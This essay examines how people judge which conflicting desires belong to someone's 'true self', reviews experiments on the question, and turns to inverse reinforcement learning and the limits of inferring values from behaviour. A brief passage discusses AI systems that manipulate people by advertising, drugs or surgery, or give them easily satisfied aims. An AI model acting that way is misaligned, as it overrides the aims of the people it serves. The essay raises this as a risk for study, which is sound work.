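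Other people often don't need a verdict on someone's true self either. Justin White's *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2023), discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't wrong but does it again when an argument becomes tense. White thinks she has changed, because she now values herself under a different description, but still partly sees the world as her old self did, so an apology seems called for when things get tense. He contrasts her with people who say "that's not who I really am" and have no interest in changing. A friend can tell the difference from what Samantha does next, such as whether she is annoyed with herself and tries again. The friend would also be wise not to take the apology as an admission that she was wrong.

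Choosing between conflicting attitudes is harder when one person has to do it for another. Suppose a woman is arranging care for her partially senile mother, who used to say she never wanted to be a burden and now loves helping to prepare the family's meals. The daughter can find out how steady each attitude is, and how much her mother would miss the cooking, without deciding which attitude belongs to her mother's true self. But if the two conflict, she will still have to choose which to honour.

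## How people decide which desires belong to the true self

Much of the evidence for the theories above consists of reactions to imaginary people. The unwilling addict's craving seems alien to him, and many readers side with Friedman's woman in her hatred of the dishes. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have presented varied versions of such cases to members of the public to test whether these reactions depend on whether a desire is first-order or higher-order, or on its moral content.

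### Reversing the addict

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, compares two versions of the addict's case. In the first, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving is not part of her true self. In the second, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends use the drug and joining them would be the easiest way to fit in. People tend to count this aversion as part of her true self. If they went by her higher-order desire, which is her wish in both versions, they would think the aversion was as alien to her as the craving.

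Knobe concludes that we think the addict's craving is alien to her because it is a craving for heroin, not because she rejects it. On his account, people tend to think that whatever draws a person towards something bad is not part of who she really is. He suggests, more tentatively, that philosophers thought otherwise because the two reasons are easy to confuse. When someone completely rejects an urge on reflection, we usually think the urge is bad too.

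But the two versions differ in more than moral content. The second Sandra's wish comes from wanting to fit in with her friends, so a follower of Dworkin could say it lacks procedural independence. A fairer reversal would have her form the wish alone and after long thought.

Knobe's third case avoids both problems. Sandra, a student, strongly wants to specialise in subject A, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to study B. She stays up at night reading about A, thinks this is a big mistake, and wants to stop wanting to study it. Neither subject is morally better. Knobe reports, without giving figures, that most people think the desire to study A comes from her true self, which is the opposite of what the hierarchical view implies.

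### Changes for the better and for the worse

Knobe's explanation draws on earlier experiments. In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), 130 participants read about people who had changed. For example, a man had gone from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, or the reverse. Some changes were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer one kind of computer to another. Participants then chose what had caused each change: the person's "true self" (the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his "surface self" (things he had learned from society or others), or neither. They also rated how far he was now being true to the deepest aspects of himself.

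Participants credited the true self with more changes for the better than for the worse. Whether a change was for the better or for the worse accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in their choices, after allowing for the other factors in the design. This is a very large effect, and small studies often produce overestimates. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans and found 20 per cent. On average, their participants credited the true self with 2.72 out of four changes for the better and 2.14 out of four for the worse. On the nine-point rating, the averages were 6.81 and 5.23.

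So the effect is real, but it has exceptions. Participants in the replication still attributed just over half of the changes for the worse to the true self. In the story about alcoholism, 267 of 408 participants attributed the good change to the true self, and only 139 of 395 attributed the bad one to it. But in a story about a boss, 233 of 395 attributed the bad change to the true self, and only 180 of 408 the good one. Perhaps people suspect that a newly considerate boss has other motives.

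The definition of "surface self" also gives someone who thinks that people learn racism from society a reason to choose that answer for a man who becomes racist, even if she doesn't believe that people in general are good deep down. But the nine-point rating, which doesn't mention society, produced the same pattern, so the definition can't be the whole explanation.

The second study tested whether participants' own morals affected their judgments. Participants read about some changes that conservatives would tend to welcome, such as from atheism to religion, and others that liberals would, such as from sexism to egalitarianism. They rated how far each change was the emergence of a true self that had always been calling the person in that direction. In Lee and Feldman's replication, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives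 gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63.

In the original study, with 201 participants, this interaction between politics and type of change accounted for 4 per cent of the variation, compared with 35 per cent in the replication. A change in method may explain part of the increase. The original required everyone to choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman also allowed "independent" and "other", so the people who chose "liberal" or "conservative" probably had firmer views.

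Neither study shows whether it matters if a desire is first-order or higher-order. The stories described changes over time rather than a conflict within a person, and a man who was greedy and is now generous may never have had any desires about his greed.

The third study, summarised by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, did describe a conflict. A man believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute his desire to his true self, and conservatives his belief. Both groups read about the same man, so the structure of his desires can't explain why they disagreed. They may have disagreed partly about facts, since someone who thinks sexual orientation is innate and religion is learned could consider the desire deeper without approving of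 it.

Another version of the story reversed the conflict, with a man who approved of same-sex couples on principle but felt repulsed by them. Many participants thought both the principle and the repulsion belonged to his true self. If only moral content mattered, at least the liberal participants would have dismissed the repulsion, so people seem to give some weight to a feeling just because it is a feeling.

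The third study is the most relevant to Friedman's case, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two. Lee and Feldman left it out of their replication because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive subject on which American attitudes change quickly. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other replication.

### Who believes in a good true self

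Strohminger, Knobe and Newman concluded in their review of this research, *The True Self* (2017), that people distinguish the true self from the self in general. People readily accept that someone else has bad motives and that these are his own, but are reluctant to think he is bad deep down. They also regard moral traits as more essential to who someone is than memories or preferences. Frontotemporal dementia mainly damages moral capacities, and relatives of patients with it see a greater change in who the patient is deep down than relatives of Alzheimer's patients do.

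Even people with a low opinion of humanity share this belief. De Freitas and colleagues measured misanthropy among 280 Americans with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". The more misanthropic participants were more likely to predict that a reformed person would return to bad behaviour. But the few dozen most misanthropic still thought that good changes reflected the true self more than bad changes did, by 5.92 to 4.10 on a nine-point scale.

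A second experiment avoided the phrase "true self" by asking about weakness of will. In one version, an assassin named John decides to give up killing, but the next day the money tempts him into another job. In the other, he decides to carry on, but the next day his feeling that killing is wrong stops him, as Huck's sympathy stops him from betraying Jim. John goes against his own decision in both versions, yet people were more inclined to call him weak-willed in the first. Participants' misanthropy did not affect this result either.

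De Freitas and colleagues also ran Newman's first study in four countries. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 119 participants in the United States, 204 in Colombia, 102 in Singapore and 126 in Russia. Participants in all four countries credited the true self with good changes more than with bad or neutral ones, and all the effects were large. But the samples outside the United States came from public universities, and in Singapore the attention check removed 68 of 170 people.

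A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the review, argued that this idea of the true self is specific to the modern West. In the contributor's view, people long identified a person's true self with her social roles and duties, and the idea of a lone, authentic individual came largely from Romanticism. This is hard to test, because the students in Bogotá and Singapore may have grown up with the same modern ideas, and researchers can't survey people from the sixteenth century. If the historical claim is right, earlier readers might have found it obvious that the woman's duty to wash up was more truly hers than her hatred of it.

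The review offers two explanations for why people tend to believe that true selves are good. The belief may be pleasant or help people trust each other. Or it may come from essentialism, the habit of thinking that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. The second explanation fits the finding that people also think nations, rock bands and academic conferences retain more of their identity when they improve than when they deteriorate. The first explains this finding less well, because few people have a personal stake in believing that conferences are good deep down.

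Some commentators suspected that people believe their true selves are good just to flatter themselves. Strohminger replied in the Cognition and Culture discussion that people are just as ready to attribute good true selves to others. Later data suggest that self-flattery still plays some part. When Lee and Feldman directly asked participants to rate how morally good true selves were, from 0 to 100, participants rated their own at 82.8 on average and the average person's at 71.8.

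Kim, Christy and colleagues (2018), in *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values*, found that people who were focusing on being authentic said they would need more money to break a moral norm. Asking people what their true selves want may therefore change their answers as well as reveal what they already thought.

Judgments about addiction fit the same pattern. In one experiment in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants read about Jim, who took either a good or a bad drug and became either a better or a worse person. They thought he had moved much further from his true self when he became worse, whichever drug he took. But when they rated how far he had become a different person, a good drug that improved him seemed to change him about as much as a drug that made him worse, which the theory had not predicted.

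### Head or heart

Moral content clearly matters, but the cases of Knobe's student and the man who felt repulsed suggest that feelings also have some influence of their own. Later experiments measured both influences together. The figures below come from the *Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul*.

In the first experiment, 1,199 participants considered a person whose head and gut disagreed about whether to do something neutral, such as buying a sandwich, or bad, such as stealing one. Participants rated how far the person authentically preferred to do it, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference. The average rating was 3.44 when the gut favoured the action and 3.18 when the head did, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. The difference between neutral and bad actions was about five times as large, at 0.91 standard deviations, with average ratings of 3.98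 and 2.63.

The preference for the gut is also inconsistent. It was clear when the description mentioned deliberation first, but not statistically significant when intuition came first. In a further experiment, it was stronger for neutral choices, such as between a cat and a dog, than for political ones, such as those about abortion or gun control.

In explaining their answers, about 51 per cent of participants said the head revealed the person's authentic preference when the gut favoured a bad action, and 15 per cent said the gut did. When the head favoured the bad action, 46 per cent chose the gut and 15 per cent the head. Only about a third said the preference was authentic because it was for the right thing. Yet when the researchers put the question in general terms to another 200 people, 56 per cent said that gut instinct reveals what someone truly prefers in a moral decision, 30 per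 cent chose careful thought, and 11.5 per cent chose whatever is good or right. People seem to have a theory about where the true self lies but apply it only when they approve of the result.

Two more experiments examined the belief that a person is good deep down. In one, participants predicted the vote of someone whose head and gut favoured different candidates, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Harris's supporters were more likely to predict a vote for Harris the more they believed that the voter had a good true self. The corresponding effect among Trump's supporters was not statistically significant. In the other, the researchers described someone undecided about abortion as having either a fundamentally good or a fundamentally bad true self. Participants attributed views closer to their own to the person when the true self was described as good. This is stronger evidence than a correlation,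 because the researchers controlled the description.

These experiments compare intuition with deliberation, not first-order desires with higher-order ones. A man can deliberately choose the aisle seat on a plane without having any desire about his desires. So there is good evidence that moral content affects judgements about true selves, but rather less about whether it makes any separate difference if a desire is first-order or higher-order.

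Averages also hide differences between people. In *True to which self?*, a series of studies with 3,264 participants, people were more satisfied with resisting temptation the more they relied on reason rather than feelings to guide their decisions. Satisfaction doesn't prove that a decision came from someone's true self, but a rule that always favoured feelings over reason would probably misjudge people who habitually rely on reason.

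### What this means for Friedman's case

None of these experiments tested the case of the woman who hates the dishes, but they support the suspicion that readers side with her hatred partly because they dislike her principle. Her hatred is also a feeling, and people seem slightly more inclined to count feelings as part of the true self. In the case of the pacifist who wants to hit people, readers' moral views conflict with this preference for feelings, and the moral views have a much stronger effect. A reader who thinks wives ought to keep house would presumably find the woman's sense of duty more authentic than her hatred.

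This suggests that a reader's verdict about the woman's true self is poor evidence of what she cares about. Readers with different morals are likely to reach different verdicts from the same facts about her, but what she cares about doesn't depend on who is reading.

The argument weakens Friedman's stronger conclusion, that the impulse represents the woman better than her principle does. It equally weakens the hierarchical view, which has relied on the example of the unwilling addict for half a century. It is safer to conclude only that a desire can be higher-order without representing the person, because desires about desires have causes regardless of how people feel about housework.

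Strohminger and colleagues go further and conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They argue that what counts as part of it depends on the observer's values, and that people believe in it despite the evidence, as when they insist that a thoroughly nasty man is good deep down. This conclusion seems hasty, because the experiments show that people are bad at detecting true selves, not that true selves don't exist. Parents' beliefs about their children's musical talent are also biased and resistant to evidence, but some children are talented.

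Another contributor to Cognition and Culture suggested that "true self" may refer to something researchers could verify. Dying people often report regrets about how they lived, which the contributor took to mean that people commonly act against their own deep moral compass. Such regrets are evidence of what people value, but they don't show that people's deepest values are moral ones, since someone who is dying may also regret having been too dutiful.

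Another reply to the debunkers is that the concept of a true self is value-laden but that this is not a defect. Knobe observes that if an academic paper contains a lot of pointless material and one valuable idea, we tend to say the paper is really about that idea. A reader who says this hasn't misread the paper. "Cruel" is also value-laden, and people who disagree about whether a remark was cruel may disagree about morals, but one of them can still be right. If a person's true self is by definition whatever draws her towards the good, then liberals and conservatives disagree about the torn man because they disagree about what is good. And if the standard imposed on Friedman's woman is unjust, a reader who takes her hatred to be part of her true self may be using the concept correctly.

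This is a coherent view of the concept, but it makes the true self useless as evidence of what a person values, because an observer would have to decide what is good before identifying anyone's true self. The observer would have to say, for example, that JoJo, the tyrant's son, has a kind true self, although JoJo values cruelty.

*What is my "true self"?*, a reply on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics to a newspaper column by Knobe, rejects a concept of the true self that depends on our own values. It argues that an account of who someone really is should allow for features we dislike, such as racism or opportunism. We might define the true self by a person's deepest commitments or by their stable, unchosen desires, but we have to apply the definition consistently. Knobe's column discussed Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a cure while fighting his own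 attraction to men. If we go by commitments, we must accept that Pierpont has to resist urges we consider perfectly innocent in order to be true to himself. If we go by unchosen desires, we must accept that some people are true to themselves when they do things we condemn.

Accepting such results doesn't mean recommending them. Practical Ethics points out that authenticity might give Pierpont a reason to suppress his desires, but that concern for his well-being might outweigh that reason. It holds that both his faith and his attraction to men define who he is. On that view, what he should do is a moral question about which of these features is worth being faithful to.

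The demand for consistency is reasonable, but it commits everyone in Friedman's case to conclusions they may not like. If a visitor sides with the woman's hatred of the dishes because it survived years of training, he must also side with the pacifist's urge to hit people. If her husband sides with her principle because she endorses it, he must side with her again if she thinks it over and endorses leaving him. But an observer can apply a bad criterion consistently, so consistency alone can't determine which criterion to adopt.

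Asking only what a person values, without using the phrase "true self", would not remove the bias. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) found in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that people's moral views also affect their judgements about what someone values and whether he is happy, and traced these effects to beliefs about the true self. An observer could check for this bias by imagining the same conflict with the moral content reversed, or by showing his evidence to someone whose morals differ from his. If a feminist and a traditionalist both conclude from the same facts about the woman's evenings that she cares about being more than a servant, their own values are less likely to explain the conclusion.

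## What behaviour can and cannot show about a divided person

People who judge another person's values by intuition are likely to let their own morals affect the judgement. A method that inferred values mechanically from behaviour might avoid this. The most developed such method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain an agent's observed behaviour.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a computer system a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For chess, the numbers are easy to choose: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is much less clear what numbers would train a robot to clean a table. Inverse reinforcement learning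 therefore starts with people doing the task and infers a reward function that would explain what they do.

In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But route choice is a favourable case, because few people who prefer the quicker road wish they didn't.

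According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), how much an error in an inferred reward function matters depends on what the function is used for. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate someone can use a reward function that misdescribes the person's aims, as long as the imitation works, but someone who wants to know what the person values cannot.

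### Three women who wash the dishes

Suppose a woman decides every night whether to wash the dishes or leave them. Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the more rewarding option but don't always do so. With two options, the standard model is:

P(wash) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × D))

P(wash) is the probability that she washes up. D is the reward she gets from washing minus the reward she gets from leaving the dishes, and b is how consistently she chooses the more rewarding option. If either D or b is zero, she washes up on half of all nights. If b is very large and the rewards differ, she nearly always chooses the more rewarding option. Economists who use the same formula attribute the apparent randomness to things the observer can't see, which here might include a headache or a late train.

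Suppose b is 1 and she washes up on 95 per cent of nights. The odds of her washing up are then 19 to 1, and D is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.94. The observer learns only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2.94 for washing up and 0 for leaving the dishes fit her behaviour as well as 10 and 7.06 do. If he doesn't know b, he can't determine the size of D either, since a b of 2 and a D of 1.47 also give 95 per cent. These ambiguities are fairly harmless, because washing up has the higher reward in every case.

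It matters more that D is a total. Three very different women could have a D of 2.94:

| | Feeling about the job | Principle | Fear of sanctions | D | Nights she washes up | Nights after sanctions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys washing up | 2.94 | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 95% |
| Acts on principle | −2 | 4.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 95% | 95% |
| Is afraid | −2 | 0 | 4.94 | 2.94 | 95% | 12% |

The third woman has a husband who shouts at her if he finds dirty plates. If he moves out, her D falls to −2 and she washes up on about 12 per cent of nights. Two weeks would usually be long enough to notice the difference, since she would wash up on about two nights out of fourteen and the others on about thirteen. Removing the threat is a good test for coercion, as long as she believes it has gone.

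Observing whether a woman keeps washing up after the sanctions end doesn't detect a principle she has internalised. A woman like the one in Friedman's case continues because she now puts the pressure on herself. If her upbringing was oppressive, it was so effective that nobody has to enforce it any longer, and her behaviour looks the same as that of a woman who enjoys the job.

To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence of how they feel. He could ask them, or notice that one hums at the sink and the other slams the plates. He could also give each a dishwasher. The first woman might still wash by hand for pleasure, but the second would probably load the machine with relief if her principle requires only a clean kitchen.

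Even if the observer does all this and becomes certain of the second woman's numbers, he still has to decide whether her principle is one of her values. If it is, washing up is worth 2.94 to her on balance, and a helpful friend might buy her better gloves. If the principle is a distortion left by her training, washing up is worth −2 to her, and the training makes her do it on 95 per cent of nights instead of 12. A helpful friend might then encourage her to stop. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour and feelings, so neither kind of evidence can show which is right. The observer needs a normative assumption about which parts of a person's psychology count as her values and which count as error or distortion, and he cannot derive that assumption from her behaviour.

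Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that would act on revealed preferences. Addicts choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may have adaptive preferences. A designer could try to correct for this by asking what these people would want if they were rational and well informed. But Gabriel notes that this change makes the method "no longer strictly empiricist", and that good information and good reasoning are compatible with almost any goal. The second woman, for example, may know exactly how her mother trained her and still think that a wife should keep a clean kitchen.

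### The addict and the housewife

Frankfurt's unwilling addict and the woman in Friedman's case are a useful pair for testing simple rules about which part of a divided person an observer should believe, because he acts on his impulse and she acts on her principle.

| | Unwilling addict | Woman in Friedman's case |
|---|---|---|
| First-order impulse | To take the drug | To leave the dishes |
| Higher-order desire | That the craving should not move him | That her reluctance should not move her |
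| What the person does | Takes the drug | Washes the dishes |
| Usual verdict on what the person values | Being free of the drug | Not having to do the dishes |
| Verdict of "trust behaviour" | Taking the drug | Washing the dishes |
| Verdict of "trust the higher level" | Being free of the drug | Washing the dishes |
| Verdict of "trust the impulse" | Taking the drug | Not having to do the dishes |

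An observer who trusts behaviour reaches the opposite of the usual verdict on both people. Trusting the higher-order preference gives the usual verdict on the addict but not on the woman, and trusting the impulse gives it on the woman but not on the addict. Trusting whichever desire the person does not act on gives the usual verdict on both, but it fails for Huckleberry Finn, who acts on his sympathy for Jim. It also implies that anyone who successfully gives up smoking really values cigarettes.

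Under the formula, wavering is an unreliable sign of a divided person, because it can come from indifference as easily as from conflict. A woman with no inner conflict who only slightly prefers a clean kitchen, with a D of 0.5, washes up on about 62 per cent of nights. A severe conflict may also produce no wavering if one side is much stronger. The second woman in the first table hates what she does, yet she does it on 95 per cent of nights.

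The usual verdicts are open to question, since readers' moral views seem to influence them. Someone could consistently keep the rule of trusting higher-order preferences and accept that the woman in Friedman's case values washing up. But they would have to defend the rule with an argument about what makes a desire a person's own, because her behaviour fits the opposite rule equally well.

### Why simplicity does not help

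Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't work for inferring what people want. They describe a person as a combination of two things. One is her reward function. The other is her planner, meaning whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and bad habits. Her policy is a complete account of what she would do in every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows her whole policy, so that he could learn nothing more by watching her for longer. The argument then runs as follows:

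1. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if that planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy. The observer has to find the right pair among the compatible ones.
2. Every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair. He can take any reward function he likes and combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces her policy. So her behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.
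3. He might therefore look for the simplest compatible pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair.
4. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because anyone who has the pair can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function.
5. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, since it takes very little code to construct them from the policy. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and does it. In the third, she wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option available.
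6. A sensible pair is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation.
7. Even if the observer had the sensible pair, he could reverse both parts of it. A planner that aims for the opposite of its reward function, combined with the opposite reward function, gives the same policy and is about as simple.

The dishes formula illustrates the reversal. If b is −1 and D is −2.94, P(wash) is again 95 per cent, but the formula now describes a woman who would rather leave the dishes but reliably washes them. The formula also has a counterpart to the second absurd pair. Rawat and Rust observe that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits behaviour perfectly. Here that gives about −0.05 for washing up and −3 for leaving the dishes, which only restates how often she does each.

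The second step is hard to dispute, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its proof trivial. The claims about simplicity are more open to challenge, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest description, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd pairs.

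Armstrong and Mindermann offer the sixth step only as a conjecture, which they support with examples of intricate human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference. The conjecture is plausible, but the most worrying result doesn't depend on it. If a preference and its exact opposite are about equally simple, an assistant can't use simplicity to decide whether to help or hinder.

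*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the theorem, contrasts this with physics. If two versions of general relativity make identical predictions, a physicist can use either and never regret the choice. An assistant choosing between two accounts that make identical predictions about a woman's evenings may regret it, because she may want what one account attributes to her and dread what the other does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, with no assumptions about the planner, whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

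The theorem matters in practice, even though common sense excludes absurd pairs of reward function and planner, such as one in which people always do what they least want to. Common sense doesn't exclude either of two descriptions of the woman who washes up on principle, and philosophers have defended both. In one, her reward function includes the principle and her planner is sound. In the other, her reward function is just her dislike of the job, and conditioning has distorted her planner.

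Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss AI systems that change how a person behaves, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery. Her new behaviour may mean that she has new aims and pursues them rationally, or that she wants what she always wanted but cannot act on it. They say that the system has overridden her reward function if it puts her in a situation where she does badly by that function's standard. This definition captures what seems wrong with hypnotising somebody into smoking, but an observer can apply it only after deciding what the person's reward function is.

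They also warn that the system might have reason to give her aims that are extremely easy to satisfy, even if it thinks there is only a very small chance that those aims would be truly hers. The small chance of a huge success could outweigh the likely loss. She might end up much like the contented housewife.

### Modelling particular mistakes

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards would let observers infer the rest from enough data. Some researchers had already tried assuming that people make specific, familiar kinds of mistakes.

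Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, began with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats all departures from rationality as random noise may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. So they built a model that allows for two systematic errors, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight a person gives to a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that.

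For example, suppose a person weights each sum of money by 1 divided by (1 + the delay in days). Then $100 today counts for 100 and $110 tomorrow for 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts for about 3.23 and $110 in 31 days for about 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Some people foresee that they will change their minds and others don't. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Both routes would be strange if Alice and Beth were rational and simply preferred doughnuts, because there is another doughnut shop closer to where they start.

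Evans and colleagues then considered someone who ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that does not allow for inconsistency over time infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Their own model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the person prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people they asked agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, and the second has a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Still, about half of the participants did not infer a preference for doughnuts, even though the person chose them two times out of three.

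The result was clearer among 120 people who had already seen the person go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who lacked this background, more often suggested that the person had mistaken beliefs or just preferred the place where he ended up. So people allow for weakness when they infer preferences, but they seem to need some independent sign of what the person was trying to do.

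This kind of model can give the usual verdict on the unwilling addict. If he discounts steeply, he takes the drug whenever it is close at hand, even though he values being free of it more. In Friedman's case, correcting for the same bias would make the woman seem even keener on washing up, because the work is unpleasant now and the satisfaction of a duty done comes later. To reach Friedman's verdict, a modeller would have to add conditioning to the list of biases and say which upbringings count as conditioning. Treating the café as Alice's real preference is a normative assumption too, though few people would object to it.

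Better models of human error seem to help where people agree on what the errors are. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them by hand, and met considerable practical difficulties. If a system has to learn both the biases and the reward function from the same behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again.

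### What people assume about one another

The same theorem applies to human observers, yet they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For instance, almost everyone assumes that a woman who slams the plates and says she hates washing up does hate it. Slamming and speaking are behaviour too, so they are also compatible with a planner that makes her complain about the things she loves, but people sensibly ignore that possibility. Perhaps an AI system could use the same assumptions.

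Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a decision comes about. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may have wanted to win money and worked out from the cards that she probably would. Or she may be attracted to Bob and have called to flatter him by losing, because she guessed from his manner that he had the better hand.

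In this one hand, the two motives are exact opposites, and both lead Alice to call. If she were a computer program, the observer could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inferences from a person's policy. But the observer would need to know what each part of the program represents, which is far harder to establish for a human brain. He would also have to assume that the states he finds are the ones that matter. If he found both a hatred of washing up and a commitment to doing it in the same brain, he would face the same problem as in Friedman's case.

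If Alice were human, we could also watch her on other occasions, such as when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would be relying on many assumptions about how people work. Those assumptions are reliable enough for most ordinary purposes, and it would be silly not to use them.

Shared assumptions help least when a person is divided. People agree that slammed plates are a sign of dislike, but they disagree about whether a principle from a strict upbringing is really the woman's own. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A system that relied on people's assumptions would have to choose whose to use. It would also have to infer those assumptions from what people say and do, which itself requires some assumptions.

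### Values that explain other values

People care about far more than they get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even without having met the cousin. A scorpion would threaten the cousin's health, and nearly everyone values health. De Font-Reaulx argues that values explain one another much as they explain actions, so an observer can infer some values from others.

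The main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. She doesn't find it rewarding to be vaccinated. She values it because she thinks it will help her to avoid flu. A utility function, which only records how much she values each outcome, leaves out the "because", and a system that relied on it might conclude that Miriam enjoys injections. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome o like this:

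V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference she expects o to make through its effect on x. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and no flu a value of 0, and believes that vaccination reduces her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The expected value is −1 with vaccination and −3 without it, so vaccination is worth 2 to her even if r is zero.

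This could help with some divided people. We could ask the woman who washes up on principle why a clean kitchen matters to her. If she says, wrongly, that her children would otherwise fall ill, some of her 4.94 depends on that mistake and should disappear once she learns the truth. If it remains, illness was probably not her reason. But if she says only that a good wife keeps a clean kitchen, she values the principle for its own sake. The formula includes that value in r and treats it the same whether or not it came from conditioning.

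De Font-Reaulx was looking for a way to predict untested preferences, not trying to refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The proposal assumes that people are fairly good at valuing the means to their ends, which is the kind of assumption their theorem shows is needed. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves some moral questions open. If someone values smoking only because he wrongly believes it is harmless, de Font-Reaulx asks, should an AI system give him what he wants or what he would want if he knew better?

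### More situations and more people

Other researchers have asked when an observer can recover a person's reward function exactly. Their results are more encouraging than Armstrong and Mindermann's, but mostly because they assume the observer already knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) counted how many numbers in a person's reward function remain unknown after observing the person's choices. With n situations and k options in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. They then proved that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, if he sees choices based on the same rewards either in two sufficiently different environments or from people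 who discount the future at two different rates. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of environments or people is varied enough. Amin and Singh (2016) had already shown, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that an observer who can design the environments himself needs only a few.

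Ending the sanctions and installing a dishwasher are changes of environment in this sense. If the observer knows b, he can calculate D before the sanctions end, after they end, and after the dishwasher arrives. These three measurements are enough to work out the woman's fear, her principle and her feeling about the job, provided that the three add together and don't change between measurements. This method uses only behaviour to find the size of her principle, but it doesn't show whether to count that principle among her values.

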